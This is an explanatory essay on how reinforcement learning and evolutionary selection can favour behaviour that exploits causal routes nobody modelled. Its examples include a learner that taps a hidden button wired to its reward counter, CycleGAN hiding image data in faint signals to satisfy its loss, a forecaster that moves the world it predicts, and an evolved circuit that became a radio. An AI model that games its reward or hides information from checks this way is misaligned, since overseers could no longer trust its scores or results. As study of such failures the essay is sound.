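# How training can select behaviour that exploits causal dependencies an agent does not represent

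## What it means to exploit a dependency without representing it

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation both try out behaviours, score the results, and make high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody has to write down why the behaviour works. The score can depend on causes the designers did not consider part of the task, such as an error in a simulator or people's reactions to a published forecast, and training sometimes produces behaviour that exploits those causes.

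A system shaped by selection can, at least in principle, make use of an outside dependency without knowing of it. People usually need to know of the dependency first. For example, a burglar who comes in through an unlocked window has normally noticed the window. It is less clear how often selected systems exploit dependencies without an internal model, and some kinds of success do require one.

### Policies, scores and selection

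Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as something that interacts with an external environment. The agent keeps an internal state and passes it to a policy, which returns an action. The policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does, and in current systems it is often a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of those numbers. Here, "training score" covers reward, fitness in evolutionary methods, and loss in other kinds of training. A dependency is a causal link through which the agent's behaviour, or some outside factor, affects that score.

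*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that illustrates all of these terms. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. "Always go right" is a policy. The training score is one point for reaching the cheese and zero for missing it.

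A mouse with a model of the ice and the cheese can work out which way to go before it moves. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. This is model-based planning, in which an agent predicts the result of each action and compares the predictions to choose one. A model-free learner can reach the same choice by trying both directions a few hundred times and recording how often each succeeds. Its success rate for going right settles near 0.70, but it would be the same if there were no ice and the cheese were on the right 70% of the time, so the number doesn't separate the effect of the ice from the location of the cheese.

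Textbooks define model-free methods in a similar way. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), these methods try to learn the best policy directly from experience without explicitly modelling the environment. Some learn values, as the tallying mouse does, while others, such as policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy's own parameters towards higher reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less storage than a full model of the environment. Both definitions describe what the algorithm does during training, and neither specifies what a large network contains afterwards.

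Selection is any process that keeps or strengthens behaviour according to its measured results. This includes both evolution and reward-based learning, a comparison with a long history in psychology. Dennett (1974) wrote that the Law of Effect, the principle that rewarded responses become more frequent, is closely analogous to natural selection, because it presumes a population of stimulus-response pairs on which reward can act. Evolution compares whole individuals, whereas a gradient update adjusts one set of parameters, but both respond to the result of a behaviour, whatever the reason for it.

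The definition must also exclude luck. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any valve would, but nothing about the flow explains the rock's shape. By contrast, selection would have produced a different behaviour if behaviour had affected the score differently. A policy exploits a dependency when selection has favoured a behaviour because it raises the training score, and the score rises by a route that the designers did not intend.

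### Where a model can be missing

When people say "the system didn't know", they may mean the designers, the training algorithm or the trained policy. Cases differ in which of these lacked a model of the dependency.

When a simulator's physics code contains an error that its designers do not know about, they cannot have built knowledge of it into an agent trained in the simulator. A thermostat's designers, by contrast, understand that the heater warms the room, but the device itself holds little more than a temperature reading and a set point.

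Designers can also know about a dependency that their learning algorithm leaves out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) examines cases where something in the environment overrides the action an agent has chosen. An algorithm can learn faster if it relies on assumptions about its environment, but the policy it produces then suits the assumed environment, which may differ from the real one. The paper suggests that designers could choose the assumptions deliberately as a safety measure, to blind an agent to some property of its environment and make it easier to control.

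Whether a training algorithm uses a model also doesn't determine whether the resulting policy contains one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that a learned model may be used for planning or may merely speed up a model-free algorithm. In the second case, the model can be discarded after training, and the deployed policy may be a simple reactive rule. Model-free training, for its part, sometimes produces a network with an internal model that no one designed, and some theorems give conditions under which broad success requires one. Finding out whether a policy represents a given dependency therefore requires examining the policy itself.

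### Three tests of representation

A policy represents a dependency only if it carries internal information about that dependency and uses the information to choose actions. There are at least three ways to check this, and they sometimes give different answers.

One way to tell whether an agent represents a dependency is to look for an explicit variable. The planning mouse holds one number for the ice and another for the cheese, and an observer can read both. The variable must also play the right role. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count a model as causal only if it keeps an agent's interventions separate from its observations. In the usual notation, p(y|x) is the probability of y when one sees x, and p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when one makes x happen. Umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but opening one does not cause rain, so a model that stores only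 the correlation has not represented the causal link. Lange and Kording also give model-free reinforcement learning as a prime example of adaptive behaviour without any explicit internal model.

Neural networks rarely have labelled variables, so researchers train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the state of the dependency from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The researchers therefore alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Without that second step, the test provides little evidence about whether the network represents the dependency in the sense needed here.

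The remaining test is to change the dependency, leave the policy's parameters alone and see whether its behaviour adapts. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose that the cheese now lies on the right with probability 0.1. A planning mouse that learns of the change recomputes and goes left. A mouse with the frozen policy "always go right" keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. A thermostat likewise keeps its old policy when someone rewires the heater to cool the room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) contrasts the thermostat with advanced robotic grippers, which adjust when, for instance, one gripper becomes less responsive to its control signals.

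The tests can disagree. If the planning mouse's two numbers are permanently fixed and it gets no information about the cheese, it passes the explicit-variable test, because the numbers are there and drive its choice, but it fails to adapt. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the agent be aware of the change. That is reasonable, but it means that a failure to adapt may reflect missing information rather than a missing model. The opposite error is also possible, since a robot hand may compensate for a weak finger using a feedback rule that works across many finger strengths, with no identifiable variable for finger strength.

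The adaptation test also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the learned policy, once frozen, generally does not count. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If that is right, a search of the policy's internals can fail to find the reason for its behaviour because that reason lies in the training.

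### Two views of what training can reach

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about systems trained on a narrow task, and much of the argument has been about an imaginary forecaster. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises the short story *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* as being about a forecasting system that is ostensibly set up to maximise accuracy and ends up interfering with the world. For example, stocks rise if the system forecasts that they will.

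What might be called the narrow-domain view holds that this needs an ingredient the story leaves out. A text predictor learns which words tend to follow which, and any odd habits it picks up are about words. Even a training failure stays inside the domain. A game-playing program that learns to run to the right-hand edge of the level, when its designers wanted it to fetch the coin there, has still learned something about the game. For its behaviour to concern the outside world, the system would need a model of that world that includes itself, and some tendency to use its outputs to change the world. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a forecaster whose world model may happen to include the forecaster. Such a system could describe how people respond to its forecasts without choosing any forecast for the sake of that response.

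The word "dualist" comes from a distinction that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, and is made of the same stuff. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and point out that real agents are like Emmy. Someone who holds the narrow-domain view can agree that the computer is a physical object in a room and still think that nothing in ordinary training would teach the program to act on that fact.

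The selection view requires only that behaviour varies, that some variants change the score through their effects on the outside world, and that the process strengthens whatever scored well. Behaviour that works through the outside world can then become more common, even if no model of the causal route exists anywhere. On both views, this cannot happen without such a route. For example, a predictor scored against a fixed archive of old text cannot raise its score by changing what people write next.

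The remaining dispute is partly about words. The narrow-domain view is mostly about what a system aims at, and the selection view about what its behaviour reliably brings about. Kenton and colleagues would say that a system is trying to influence something only if it adapts counterfactually, so a frozen policy may regularly produce an outside effect without trying to. The practical difference is still considerable, because a policy with no model will keep doing what used to be rewarded after the link has gone, whereas a planner that learns the link has gone can look for another way to the same result.

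### A virus that makes caterpillars climb

One of the best-studied biological examples of what the selection view describes is a virus of the gypsy moth. Healthy caterpillars hide in bark crevices or climb down to the soil during the day, out of the way of birds. Infected caterpillars climb to the top of the tree shortly before they die, then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps to spread. Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, traced the climbing to a single viral gene, *egt*, whose enzyme inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone. They infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus and put each animal in a tall bottle lined with mesh. Caterpillars carrying either of two natural strains died high up. Those carrying a virus with the gene disrupted went back to the bottom and died there, but the climbing returned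 when the researchers restored the gene.

A virus has no nervous system and no senses, and nothing in it could serve as a model of trees, rain or the leaves below. Viruses whose hosts died higher up presumably infected more caterpillars, and the genes responsible spread. (There was no designer either, so the "unintended" part of the definition of exploitation has no application here.)

The infected caterpillar also does not seem to keep track of height. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* (Han, van Houte and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment with a related virus in beet armyworm larvae. Infected larvae lit from above died near the top of the jar, and those lit from below died at the bottom. *Phototransduction and circadian entrainment are the key pathways in the signaling mechanism* (Bhattarai, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that dying gypsy moth larvae also move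 towards light. In a forest the light comes from above, so a caterpillar that heads for it goes up. When the light comes from below, the caterpillar still heads for it, even though going down is useless to the virus. A frozen policy fails the adaptation test in the same way.

The genetics of climbing are more complicated than a single "gene for climbing". In the beet armyworm, Han and colleagues found that larvae infected with the natural strain of the virus lived for about 74 hours on average. Larvae infected with a strain missing most of the *egt* gene lived for about 65 hours and died before the climbing would have started, so in this species the gene may only keep the host alive long enough to climb. *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* (Masoudi, Joseph and Keyhani, 2024) reports that another virus causes climbing without needing *egt*, and that several fungi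 produce the same effect by different molecular means. These findings are consistent with the selection view, because a process that responds only to results should be expected to settle on whatever happens to work, even if the mechanism is indirect.

The selection view is therefore at least coherent, because behaviour can depend in detail on an outside fact that nothing in the system represents. The virus is a weaker guide to machine learning in one respect, because it never had a narrow domain. It was selected for reproduction in real forests, where height, light and rain affected its success from the beginning. A program trained in a simulator or on stored text may have no comparable causal path from its behaviour to its score, and finding out whether it does requires checking each causal link in its particular training set-up.

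## A worked example: a planner and a reward-trained learner with one hidden button

Suppose an agent spends each episode at a desk with a tray of parts. It can sort the tray, which earns a reward of 1, or tap the underside of the desk, which the designers expect to earn nothing. But a forgotten button under the desk is wired to the reward counter, and each tap adds 3.

### The planner

The planner's model predicts a reward of 1 for working and 0 for tapping. The planner compares these predictions and chooses to work, and it will do the same in every later episode. A faster or deeper search would not help, because the error is in the predictions it compares.

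A planner that keeps learning from data can do better, but only if it first taps by accident, because it will never choose to tap before then. After that one tap, it records a reward of 3, the comparison reverses, and it taps every time.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes this problem in agents that learned a model of a small maze while moving through it. Two versions of his Dyna-Q design started with a model in which any untried action gave no reward and left the agent where it was. In one experiment, Sutton blocked the short route to the goal after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, and both versions found the new route within about 800 steps. In another, he kept the old route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the version with an exploration bonus, an extra value for actions it had not tried for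 a long time, found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, this version had received slightly less reward than it could have, because it kept trying inferior moves.

The two experiments differ in the direction of the model's error. If a planner overestimates the reward from a route, it will take the route, and the missing reward corrects its model. Not knowing about the hidden button makes the planner underestimate the reward, so it avoids the route and collects no evidence that would correct the error.

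A planner can also learn a false causal link from data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that enters a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so entering and hugging whichever bear is there gives 0.25 on average. Suppose the agent's past data come from a policy that mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. A model that predicts reward from the actions alone will then predict a reward of nearly 1 for entering and hugging. The planner therefore goes to the forest, even though staying at home gives 0.6, which is more than even the best forest policy earns on average. Learning from an accidental tap carries no such risk as long as the accident is unrelated to anything else that affects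 the counter.

### The policy gradient

The reward-trained learner's whole policy is one adjustable number, θ, and it has no predictions to compare. Its probability of tapping is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ is the logit of p. When θ is zero, the two actions are equally likely, and when θ is large and negative, the learner almost never taps. In each episode, the learner draws an action at random with these probabilities, receives a reward R and adjusts θ.

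The size of the adjustment comes from a short derivation. Write π(a) for the probability of action a and r(a) for the average reward that the world pays for it. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(a) · r(a).

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change θ to raise the expected reward, is

∇J = Σ r(a) · ∇π(a).

From calculus, ∇π(a) = π(a) · ∇log π(a). Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the actions that the learner takes:

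∇J = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a) = E[R · ∇log π(a)].

The learner can therefore make an estimate from a single episode. It finds the change in θ that would make its latest action more likely, multiplies it by the reward and by a small step size α, and adds the result to θ. Williams (1992) presented a general class of such rules, called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

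No term in this formula describes how the action causes R. The button, the wire and the counter affect the update only through the value of R. The same is true over many steps. The probability of a sequence of events is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, shows that the environment's terms then drop out, because they do not depend on the policy's parameters and so their gradient is zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that the method needs only sampled values of the reward, and that it still works when the environment's dynamics are discontinuous or unknown. The drawback is noise, which often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

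### How long discovery takes

For the sigmoid policy, ∇log π(a) is 1 − p after a tap and −p after work. A tap happens with probability p and changes θ by α · 3 · (1 − p). Work happens with probability 1 − p and changes θ by −α · 1 · p. The average change per episode is therefore

α · p(1 − p) · (3 − 1).

This is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so on average the learner becomes more likely to tap the button. With α = 0.1, p takes about 540 updates to rise from 1% to 50%, and about 540 more to reach 99%. The learner taps about 28 times in the first stretch, whereas the planner needed to tap once.

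The drift is much slower from a lower starting probability, because the learner seldom samples the action and because a given change in θ moves a small probability only slightly. For small p, reaching 50% takes roughly 5/p updates. That is about 50,000 updates starting from one in ten thousand, and about 5 million starting from one in a million.

These figures describe the average path, but a real run moves in jumps. If the probability of a tap starts at one in a million, the first tap raises θ by 0.3, which increases that probability to only about 1.35 in a million. Most runs of ordinary length would contain no taps. The chance of none in 100,000 episodes is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. In those runs, tapping becomes slightly less likely because the reward for working lowers θ a little in each episode.

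Suppose someone cuts the wire once the learner is tapping 99% of the time, so that tapping gives a reward of 0. The learning planner taps once more, records the 0 and returns to work. The reward-trained learner, if training continues, needs about 1,080 updates to bring tapping down to 50%. If training has ended, it goes on tapping, like the mouse with the frozen policy.

### Conditions for selection

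The calculation depends on the learner sometimes pressing the button. If p were exactly zero, the average change would also be zero, however large the reward for pressing it. Q-learning and Sarsa, model-free methods that store a value for each action, also need the action to occur before they can learn what reward it brings. Designers affect whether it occurs when they choose the starting policy and how much random exploration to add.

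The behaviour must also affect the training score. If the wire ran to a lamp in the corridor, tapping would still affect the world, but training would not respond to it. Timing also matters because, in the version of the formula that OpenAI recommends, each action gets credit only for rewards that come after it in the same episode. An effect that arrives after the episode ends, for example by changing the data on which the learner trains next, does not contribute to the current update.

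Finally, credit must reach the parameters that produced the behaviour. If a loose joint in a robot arm caused the taps, the learner would still receive the reward of 3, but changing θ would not make the joint looser. Credit can also be too diffuse to be useful. If an episode has a thousand actions and only a total reward at the end, the update strengthens every action in proportion to that total, and only averaging over many episodes separates the tap from the other actions.

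None of these conditions requires a model of the button. The trained policy in the example could not contain one, because it is a single number and does not represent the wires.

### What backpropagation can credit

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how each parameter affects a loss by working backwards through the calculation that produced it and multiplying derivatives. Ordinarily, backpropagation differentiates the loss itself, so it can only follow routes that are part of that calculation. Reinforcement learners also use backpropagation to find ∇log π(a) inside the policy network, but the reward comes from outside the network as a plain number.

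Suppose the designers write a formula for the expected reward, based on the reward they believe each action gives, and train the policy by differentiating it without ever running the machine. The formula is p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1, and its derivative with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). This is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so training pushes the policy away from the button. The policy gradient on the same machine is +2p(1 − p). The two methods push the policy in opposite directions because only the second uses the rewards the machine actually gives.

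Even so, the calculation may contain a route that its designers never considered. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports such a route in an image-translation system. CycleGAN trains two networks together. In the paper's experiment, network F turned aerial photographs into street maps, and network G turned maps into aerial photographs. One part of the loss penalised images that did not look like real examples of their type. Another part, the cycle loss, penalised any difference between an original image and the version produced by passing it through both networks. CycleGAN's designers hoped that this would make the map preserve the meaning of the photograph.

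But a street map leaves out most of what is in a photograph, such as roof colours and tree positions, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph exactly. Chu and colleagues trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. That area looked solid grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When the researchers amplified the contrast of generated maps, they found a faint pattern of fine detail even in areas that had looked empty.

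They then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Smoothly varying noise did much less harm, so most of the information about the photograph was in the fine, faint signal rather than in the visible map. In another test, they pasted a tree into a field in two places, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. The reconstruction contained both trees.

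The faint signal lowered the loss in a way the designers did not intend, and F could learn to produce it without a description of G. The loss depended on G's output, which depended on every pixel of the map, so backpropagation carried the error back through G and adjusted F's parameters. G also changed during training. Chu and colleagues observed that smaller and smaller alterations to a map became enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, and they describe G as cooperating.

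This case differs from the button because the whole route from F through G to the loss was differentiable. The training software computed the derivatives exactly, but the designers did not know what those derivatives would favour. If the only route had run through a person looking at the map and responding, backpropagation would have had no derivative to use.

### Rewarding behaviour that does nothing

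So far the rewarded behaviour has always affected the score. But because the update contains no term for causes, it also strengthens behaviour that merely happens to come before a reward. In the classic demonstration, described in Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, eight hungry pigeons were fed at fixed intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed rituals so distinct that two observers counting them always agreed. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

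Skinner proposed that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. One bird, fed once a minute, settled into a sideways hop, and after the food stopped altogether it hopped more than 10,000 times before it stopped. When Skinner restarted the timed feeding, the hop returned. He let it die out again and restarted the feeding once more, and this time the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

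The learner at the desk can do something similar. Suppose that both actions pay 1. Each reward makes the latest action a little more likely, so θ changes in every episode even though its average change is zero. If the learner starts from even odds with α = 0.1, θ has a standard deviation of about 1.45 across runs after 1,000 episodes. At that value, one action is more than four times as likely as the other, and roughly a third of runs would end with a preference at least that strong. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the reward that the learner expected, before making the update. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, and here it removes the problem completely, because a reward of 1 minus an expected reward of 1 gives an update of zero.

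It is less clear that Skinner's pigeons were doing this. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four birds and recorded what each bird did in every second between food deliveries. Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next delivery approached, all four eventually pecked at the wall that held the feeder.

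The way the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so this behaviour coincided with food most often. If coinciding with food were enough to reinforce a behaviour, this one should have grown stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it, in one bird between the seventh and eighth sessions, with no earlier pecking to reinforce. Food makes pigeons peck, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that in most cases the birds came to peck in anticipation of it, though they accept that this doesn't explain every case. They also describe an experiment in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck turned off the light and cancelled the food.

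Staddon and Simmelhag argue that an explanation by selection requires something to select. White mice bred for 20 generations without regard to colour will still be white because they started white, so "accidental selection" shouldn't get credit for their colour. In their view, reward can explain a behaviour only to the extent that the reward depended on it, and the rest comes from whatever first generated the behaviour. They allow that a few coincidences might produce a short-lived superstition.

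Skinner stood by his observation, writing in a passage reproduced on the page for the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated it many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. That unpredictability fits his hopping bird, which later took up walking, better than it fits four birds that all ended up pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals he saw were the variable activities that follow a meal, which are often more striking than the pecking. Both experiments were small, but Staddon and Simmelhag's has the better record of what the birds were doing when food arrived, and in that record coincidence with food did not determine which behaviour survived.

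A habit in a trained system is therefore weak evidence that the habit raises the score. It may do so, but it may also have arisen through drift or been common before training began. One way to check is to prevent the behaviour and see whether the score falls.

A system can also come to depend on a signal that has no effect on its reward. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, describe an agent that pulls a lever to open a door and earns reward when the door opens. A light shows whether the door is open but does not affect the reward. In a simplified numerical version of this task, they trained a model-free agent, an agent with an ordinary learned model, and an agent that first worked out which variables caused which. All three earned about 19 points per episode. The researchers then reversed the relation between the door and the light. The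 model-free agent's score fell to 9.6, and that of the agent with the ordinary model fell to 1.3. Caron and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the learned model, which had also learned that the light brought reward and repeated this mistake in its simulated episodes.

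## The evolved circuit that became a radio

Some electronic circuits evolved at the University of Sussex came to depend on a signal that nobody had planned. Paul Layzell was using an evolutionary program to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a fixed rate, but some of the high-scoring circuits were not oscillators. Bird and Layzell concluded in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that these circuits were picking up radio waves from nearby PCs and passing them on as output.

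### The board and the score

Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them as external components, at some expense. Layzell wanted an oscillator with a precise frequency of 25 kHz and no capacitors.

His evolvable motherboard was a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for plug-in components. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the number of switches as about 1,500. Ten transistors went into the sockets, and the pattern of open and closed switches determined how they were connected. The switches were semiconductor devices too, and had a little resistance, capacitance and inductance, so they could affect how a circuit behaved.

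A genetic algorithm chose the switch settings. It treated each complete list of settings as a genotype, set the switches to match, measured the output and ranked the circuits by score. Higher-ranked circuits were more likely to become parents. The algorithm made new lists by joining part of one parent's list to part of another's and changing some entries at random, and it always kept the best circuit. Every test took place on the real board, in the room where it happened to be.

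The scoring rule needed some care. A network of transistors oscillates only at precise operating voltages and currents, which random switch settings almost never produce. Layzell's preliminary experiments, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, confirmed this. Selection had nothing to work on, as with the learner at the desk that never taps the button. He therefore rewarded the strength of the output even when the output was only noise. The formula was

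fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz,

fitness = a otherwise.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency, over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The ratio f_min/f_max divides the lowest frequency reading by the highest, so it equals 1 when the frequency is constant and is smaller when it varies. The constant k depends on the frequency-to-voltage converter used for the measurements, which gave 3 volts at 25 kHz.

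Layzell set the threshold at 60 Hz to avoid mistaking the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity for oscillation. This excluded one signal from the surroundings, but the formula did not exclude signals from the PCs.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

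### How a receiver could score like an oscillator

The formula scores an oscillation the same way regardless of its source. Suppose amplitude is measured in volts, like the converter's reading, so that k is 0.12 volts per kHz. A dead circuit scores 0. A circuit that puts out 5 mV of noise scores 0.005, because the converter responded only to signals above 10 mV, so the frequency term is zero. A circuit that relays a 30 mV radio signal with an average frequency of 24 kHz, and whose lowest reading is 90% of its highest, scores 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.9 × 24, or about 2.6. A steady 100 mV oscillator at exactly 25 kHz scores 3.1.

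These figures are invented, but they show how selection could turn a circuit that outputs noise into a radio. At first, circuits with stronger output score higher, which favours any circuit that amplifies whatever reaches it. Once an amplified signal passes 10 mV, the converter starts to register its frequency, and the second term can add far more to the score than a slightly stronger output would. From then on, selection favours any change that makes the readings steadier or brings them closer to 25 kHz, whether the circuit generates the signal or receives it.

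Bird and Layzell do not trace the radio's ancestry through these stages. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) quotes Bird's guess that "probably one sudden key mutation" let the circuit pick up radio frequencies. That is compatible with a gradual start, since a circuit already selected for amplification would need only a suitable input.

The copper tracks printed on the circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open programmable switch. The switch behaved as an input with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, although an open switch normally counts as no connection. An input with such high impedance draws almost no current, so the transistors could amplify even the faint voltage that a radio wave produces in a strip of copper.

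Many of the non-oscillating circuits also responded to people. When someone put a hand near the circuit, its steady output voltage rose and stayed high, but the voltage fell again if the person touched something earthed. This confirmed the high impedance but did not identify the source of the radio signal. Bird and Layzell state that nearby PCs generated the signal but describe no trial with the PCs switched off.

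The radios' output was weak, at roughly 10–50 mV, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly on an oscilloscope. But the scoring period lasted only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the signal was apparently steady enough over that time. A longer measurement would probably have lowered the radios' scores by exposing more of the fluctuation.

The journal that published the later paper by Bird and colleagues printed a correction about this part of the experiment. After mentioning the aerial and the high impedance, the printed version continued "We achieved this", which implied that the researchers had designed the radio. The corrected sentence begins "The circuits achieved this".

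### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Layzell had already found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them. The oscilloscope gave them a path to zero volts through its internal resistance of 10 million ohms. To check this, the researchers simulated one of the circuits with an ordinary resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

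Some evolved oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. Yet when the researchers set up such a circuit again from scratch, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed if they set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit depended on some starting condition, perhaps an electric charge, that arose only when the switches changed in a particular sequence. Disconnecting the iron would then have sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply and knocked the circuit out of a state it could not regain by itself.

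Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) has a similar story from Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolvable systems. Researchers would sometimes power an experiment through a faulty wire by mistake, and when they repaired the wire, many of the most promising circuits often stopped working.

Even the true oscillators depended on details that nobody had specified. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

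### Thompson's tone discriminator

An earlier experiment at Sussex shows in more detail what such a circuit uses. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson evolved a population of 50 circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and connections software can reset. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuits had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

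The circuits had no clock to time the tones against. Each cell responded within 5 nanoseconds, but even the faster tone took about 0.1 milliseconds per cycle, 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its fitness was the difference between its average outputs for the two. Thompson had to correct this measure because small effects in the measuring electronics gave a positive score to useless circuits that just connected the input to the output, and evolution failed to produce anything better. He set two constants in the formula so that such circuits would score zero.

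The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input, and by about generation 4,100 the discrimination looked perfect. The full experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

Thompson used a program to find which of the circuit's 100 cells mattered. It fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

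Chip designers treat a logic gate as a device with two states, 0 and 1. Physically, a gate is a group of high-amplification transistors that behaves as a two-state device only if the designer avoids certain arrangements. Thompson's genetic algorithm had no rule against those arrangements, and its intermediate circuits produced waveforms that, in his words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

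The finished circuit worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures the population had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. He also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

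### Whether a circuit can represent anything

The genetic algorithm could vary only the switch settings on Layzell's board. No part of the board represented a PC, and no setting encoded where the signal came from, whether it would continue or why it raised the score. The algorithm also had no model of radio reception, and Layzell had not foreseen that the circuit would pick up radio signals.

Thompson's circuit suggests that the distinction between relying on something and representing it is useful even for a device of ten transistors, which might seem too simple to represent anything. The circuit's behaviour depends on both the tone and the temperature. To respond correctly to the tone, it must have some internal state that differs between 1 kHz and 10 kHz and controls the output, so in a minimal sense it represents the tone. It relies on the temperature without representing it, because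 it has no comparable state that tracks temperature and compensates for it. If it had one, a light bulb would not have disrupted its behaviour.

The radio is less clear-cut because the PC's signal passes through it. The amplified voltage carries information about the radio wave, and the circuit uses that voltage to produce its output. But the circuit lacks information about the dependency, namely that some machine produces the wave and that the circuit's score would fall if the machine stopped. Similarly, a loudspeaker cable carries information about a symphony without containing a model of the orchestra.

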